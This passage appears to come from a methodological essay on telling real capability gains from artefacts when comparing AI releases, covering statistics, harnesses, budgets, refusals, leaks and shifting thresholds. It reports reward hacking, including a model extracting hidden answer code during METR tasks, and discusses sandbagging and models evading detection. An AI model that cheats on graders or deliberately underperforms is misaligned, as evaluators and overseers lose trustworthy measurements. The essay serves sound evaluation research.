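With three or more releases, a single test can use all the results. Cochran's Q test extends the large-sample McNemar test to several models. Yang and Wang used it on their 14 models and got a p-value of about 5 × 10^-30 for the set of 25 problems. That shows only that the models were not all equally good. The test ignores the order of release, so it can't distinguish a rise from a fall.

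A trend test uses the order of the releases. Suppose three successive releases solve 2, 5 and 8 of 12 problems, and none fails a problem that an earlier one solved. Each step adds three solved problems and loses none, which gives a p-value of 0.25. Comparing only the first release with the last gives six added and none lost, with a p-value of 0.031.

A test can include the middle release by scoring the three releases −1, 0 and +1 and adding up, for each problem, the scores of the releases that solved it. The total is zero for the six problems that all three solved or all three failed. It is +1 for each of the other six, whether the last two releases solved the problem or only the last one did. If the releases were equally capable, every order of their results on a problem would be equally likely, so each of these six totals would be equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1. The chance that all six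 are +1 is (1/3)^6, or 0.14%, which doubles to a two-sided p-value of 0.003. If one of the six had been −1, the p-value would have been 0.077.

For the five Gemini releases that solved 0, 4, 4, 6 and 11 hard challenges, the same method gives a p-value of about 1 in 100 million if no release failed a challenge that an earlier one had solved. But the releases had different tools and numbers of attempts, and those differences can look like growing ability in a trend test as easily as in a two-release test.

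A trend can be significant even if scores rose in a single jump rather than steadily. If the first four Gemini releases had solved nothing and the fifth had solved 11, the p-value would still have been about 1 in 24 million. Estimating how fast a capability is growing requires a model of the success rates, such as a hierarchical model with a term for release date, and usually more than five releases.

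### What preregistration would fix

Many of these problems come from choices that a developer can make after seeing the scores. In a preregistration, the developer records those choices beforehand: which earlier release and final checkpoint to compare, which problem sets to pool, which test and correction to use, the direction of any one-sided test, and when to stop.

The plan should also cover runs that fail. Yang and Wang's retest of Sonnet 5 stopped early because of a usage limit, leaving ten pairs for the main comparison. In three of these, Sonnet 5 returned no reply to the flawed problem. Counting the missing replies as failures gave Sonnet 5.5 a 9–0 lead and a corrected p-value of 0.016. Excluding those pairs gave the 6–0 split and a corrected p-value of 0.125.

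Yang and Wang wrote their plan after scoring the first nine pairs but before creating the other 21, and based their main conclusions on those 21. They also recorded checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, for the problem sets. A developer could publish a checksum for a secret set of hacking challenges and later let an auditor confirm that the set had not changed, without making the challenges public.

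A developer that preregisters its tests can still follow up surprises. It could investigate any 3–0 split, then run both releases on fresh problems chosen in advance and make a public claim only if the second test was significant. In the earlier example, equally capable releases showed a split at least that strong in 8.6% of comparisons. If the second test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, both stages would give a false alarm in at most about 0.4% of such comparisons. The fresh set would have to be larger than the first, because a real rise must pass both stages. If the first stage detects 75% of real rises and the second detects 80% of those, the developer would confirm only 60%.

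## When is a difference in scores a change in capability?

A small p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation for a gap between two releases, but it doesn't show what caused the gap. The null hypothesis is that nothing relevant changed, including the tools, instructions, time limits and grading. If the evaluators gave the new release better tools, a significant result may reflect only that change.

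A larger test doesn't help with this. If new tools let an unchanged model solve problems that it could never solve before, adding problems only makes a significant result more likely. (The figures for the invented examples below are calculations made here.)

### The software around the model

Evaluators run a model inside a harness, the software that gives it the problem, lets it use tools and controls what it can remember from earlier steps. The clearest measurement of how much a harness can matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that uses unfamiliar puzzle games to test general reasoning, not dangerous capabilities. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published results for one OpenAI model on two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes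 it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
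| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

At maximum effort, the same model scored 36 points higher with the second harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

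Comparisons between releases can easily mix harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so 37 of the apparent 92 points came from switching harness. The remaining improvement is still very large.

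Readers can't correct for the effect of better settings by subtracting a fixed amount. Those settings added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and 36 for GPT-6 Astra on a different set, so the effect depends on the model, the problems or both. Evaluators have to run both releases in the same harness to separate this effect from a change in capability.

Gemini 3 Pro's hacking score has the same weakness. Google gave that release, and no earlier one, a Python tool on Windows systems, a tool for reading long files on Linux and a web search tool. Some tasks in the challenge set require the model to write an exploit for a known vulnerability, which is easier if it can look the vulnerability up.

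### Larger budgets

A model with more tokens, steps or time can explore more approaches and recover from more mistakes. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, but it scored 35.2% with no reasoning, so more effort didn't always help. TNW reports that OpenAI changed its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ExploitBench benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers can't buy. Readers' estimates of how much the new model had improved would therefore depend on when they read the page.

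Comparing releases at equal budgets solves the problem, but evaluators have to decide what to equalise. ARC Prize's cheapest Standard run, at about $26,000, used maximum effort, and its most expensive, at about $50,000, used no reasoning, so matching the effort setting would not match the cost. For a dangerous capability, the money and time an attacker would spend seem the most relevant measures.

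Evaluators can sometimes equalise budgets after the fact. Google gave earlier Gemini releases 40 steps per attempt at the hacking challenges and gave Gemini 3 Pro more. If its logs record the step at which each attempt succeeded, Google could count only Gemini 3 Pro's successes within 40 steps. The comparison is only approximate if the model was told its limit and adjusted its pace to fit. Unequal numbers of attempts need the separate adjustment described earlier.

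### Prompts and refusals

A script that checks for a secret string records the same failure whether the model couldn't find the string or refused to look for it. Safety training can therefore lower a score without removing the skill, and someone who gets past the safeguards could still use it.

Refusal rates change between releases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the new model scored 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on an automated test of following instructions while remaining safe, and that it sometimes refused harmless requests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking whether a low score reflects limited ability or refusals. Evaluators can count refusals separately or test a version without the safeguards. Google DeepMind tested Deep Think's capabilities before adding the extra safeguards it released the model with.

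Scores also depend on the model's instructions and harness. Google's harness for Gemini 3 Pro instructs the model to summarise recent observations and check its strategy before each action, and allows it up to five tries to correct a faulty command. A model given fewer tries could fail because of formatting mistakes. Running both releases with several versions of the instructions would show whether the gap in scores depends on a particular wording.

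### Leaked problems

A new release may also score higher because its training data included the test problems, or because web search turned them up during the test.

The best check for a leak is to write fresh problems that could not have been in either release's training data. Suppose a new release solves 7 of 20 old problems and 1 of 20 fresh ones that the previous release failed, with no losses on either set. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.016 for the old problems and 1 for the fresh ones. Evaluators should also test the difference between the sets, because the contrast between these p-values doesn't by itself prove a leak. Fisher's exact test suits this comparison because the two sets contain different problems, and it gives a p-value of 0.044.

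The fresh problems also have to be about as hard as the old ones. On the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the restricted set that ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard. The gap could arise because the public games leaked into the training data or because they are easier. Testing a model trained before the games were published could help distinguish these explanations, because it should show the same gap if the public games are easier and no gap if they leaked.

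Training on similar problems can raise a score even if none of the test problems has leaked. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that the company's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, through additional training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in the claim. If the claim is right, a high score on public problems may partly reflect preparation for that kind of test.

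### Graders that accept cheating

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

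| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The interval around 11.3 hours excludes both of the other estimates. It accounts for chance but not for the possibility that METR chose the wrong rule.

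Each rule for handling cheating can mislead. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly, and counting it as success may credit the model with skills it doesn't have. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

The choice would also change how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours would be more than twenty times the one for Opus 4.6. METR regards none of its three figures as robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

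Evaluators comparing two releases should at least apply the same rule for scoring cheating to both, and report whether another rule would change the result. Closing the loophole and rerunning both releases is better, and would be better for Gemini 3 Pro's two shortcut solutions. Using the same rule isn't enough if evaluators catch cheating more often in one release than in the other, because undetected cheating counts as success under any rule.

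### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This would hide a rise in capability, and adding more problems would only make the misleading low score more precise.

Google ran automated checks for sandbagging in every area it tested. For the AI research and misalignment tests, staff also read records of the attempts. They found several in which Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but they found no sandbagging. That is reassuring, though Google doesn't report the same manual search for the hacking and biology tests.

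A fall in score can be hard to interpret even after such checks. An earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower than the Gemini 2.5 models on "Oversight Pattern", a test in which a model must pursue a harmful goal without raising suspicion. The model may have been worse at the task, less willing to do it, or suspicious of the situation.

Evaluators can rewrite some problems to remove signs of a test and see whether the new release's score changes more than the old one's. They can also read the model's reasoning, if the developer has not trained the model to hide its intentions. METR warns that future models that show much less bad behaviour may have learned to avoid detection, so a lack of observed bad behaviour will not always mean that a score reflects the model's capability.

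### When the standard changes

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August 2025. Google revised its framework in September, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold in November. Because the framework changed in between, these two results alone don't show that the newer model was less dangerous.

Under Google DeepMind's February framework (2025), a model reached the critical level if it could significantly assist an attacker with few resources, "resulting in a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Under the September version, a model reaches that level if it could give attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The new definition covers more attackers but requires an estimate of the harm they would cause. Google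 says the revised framework is better calibrated to real-world harm.

The alert for Deep Think rested largely on the judgement of 15 experts, 8 from inside the company and 7 from outside, and on the model's general capabilities, rather than on a test score. The experts estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Without a published score for the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether Deep Think would have triggered the revised alert or whether Gemini 3 Pro would have triggered the old one.

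The available evidence doesn't suggest that the capability fell. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on questions about DNA cloning, and its virology score did not change significantly. The revised rules may still have been an improvement, since Google later found that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. Google also kept its safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro. But it should have reported both models' status under the old and new rules, so that readers could separate the change in the model from the change in the standard.

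Developers also change the problems themselves. By August 2025, Google DeepMind had made a few of its hacking challenges more realistic, which made them harder and lowered older models' scores. It doesn't say whether these included any of the 12 hard challenges, so those may have changed during 2025. Such a change can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro solved so many more of the 12 than Gemini 2.0 Flash, because it would have made the later test harder. In the same results, Google DeepMind left out five challenges for Gemini 2.0 Pro and warned that the scores were not directly comparable.

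Developers sometimes test a slightly different version of a model from the one they release. Google used an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro for its full set of weapons tests, its stealth and situational awareness tests, and outside safety testing. It argues that the final version showed no material change on general capability tests. That makes a large difference unlikely, but such tests could miss a change in one narrow skill. The score of 11 out of 12 on the hard hacking challenges does come from the final version.

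Google DeepMind tested Deep Think with a preliminary implementation that had a slightly different prompt and different settings for handling long outputs. It believes these differences don't meaningfully affect its assessment. Given the ARC-AGI-3 results, a developer should support such a claim by running a few of the problems on both versions.

### Rerunning the old release

The best way to deal with differences in test conditions is to rerun the old release alongside the new one. Evaluators should give both releases the same problems, harness, prompts, number of attempts and budget, and grade them by the same rules. They should alternate between the releases over the same few days, in case something in the service changes, as it apparently did when Yang and Wang retested Opus 5.

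If the harness has also changed, the evaluators can run both releases in both harnesses. Google's published hacking scores fill only two of the four places in such a table. The other two numbers here are invented:

| | Old harness and tools | New harness and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 12 (published) | 9 of 12 (invented) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 of 12 (invented) | 11 of 12 (published) |

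If these were the real scores, the new model would solve two more challenges than the old one in either harness, and either model would solve three more in the new harness than in the old one. If the new model also solved every challenge the old one did, the split between them would be 2–0, which gives a p-value of 0.50. But the published counts are also consistent with Gemini 2.5 Pro still solving only 6 with the new tools, in which case the tools would not explain the rise in its successor's score.

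The evaluators should publish the results for each problem, including the number of attempts, successes, refusals and cases of cheating, and the budget used. They can label the problems with numbers and keep the contents secret. Readers could then count the gains and losses, compare success rates and try other pass thresholds.

A matched rerun can't remove causes of a score difference that come from the model itself, such as memorised answers, more frequent refusals or recognition of the test. Evaluators still need to use fresh problems, count refusals and look for sandbagging.

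### Cost, retired models and the best harness

Rerunning old models costs money. ARC Prize's 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, or about $360,000 together. Rerunning 12 hacking challenges with 75 attempts at each would add 900 attempts. But the developer already has the problems and software, so experts would not have to write anything new. A developer could save matched reruns for releases close to an alert threshold and for public claims that a capability has changed.

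An evaluator could also rerun a random sample of the problems, but not just the gains, meaning those that only the new release solved. Suppose two equally capable releases each have an even chance of solving each of 12 problems. On average, there will be three gains and three losses, which are problems that only the old release solved. If the old release gets another try at only the three gains, it will solve half of them on average, leaving 1.5 gains and three losses. The new release would then look worse than the old one, although they are equally capable.

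Developers also remove old models from public services. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3 Pro Preview vs. 3.1 Pro Preview*, a researcher describes having to switch to the newer model mid-study because Google had deprecated the older one. This is a serious obstacle for outsiders, but a developer can keep a copy of each release for its own comparisons and give outside evaluators access. Before retiring a release, the developer could also test it on the newest problems and save the full records. Google DeepMind evidently had access to older models in August 2025, because it reported that their scores had fallen on the revised challenges.

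The hardest objection to answer is that a shared harness may be unfair to the new model. OpenAI argues that evaluations should use the same settings as its products, because a generic harness can hide what a model can do. Google gave a similar reason for changing its tools. This reasoning is right for a safety decision, because an attacker will use whatever software works best.

Developers can meet both needs by reporting two comparisons. ARC Prize now publishes results for both of its harnesses. It uses the Standard one to compare models under the same conditions and the other to measure what a model can do with its provider's own features. A developer could use the new release's best score to decide whether it has reached an alert threshold, and the matched scores to estimate how much the model has improved. If it put similar effort into both, it could also compare each release in its own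 best harness to measure progress in the whole system available to an attacker, both the model and the software around it.
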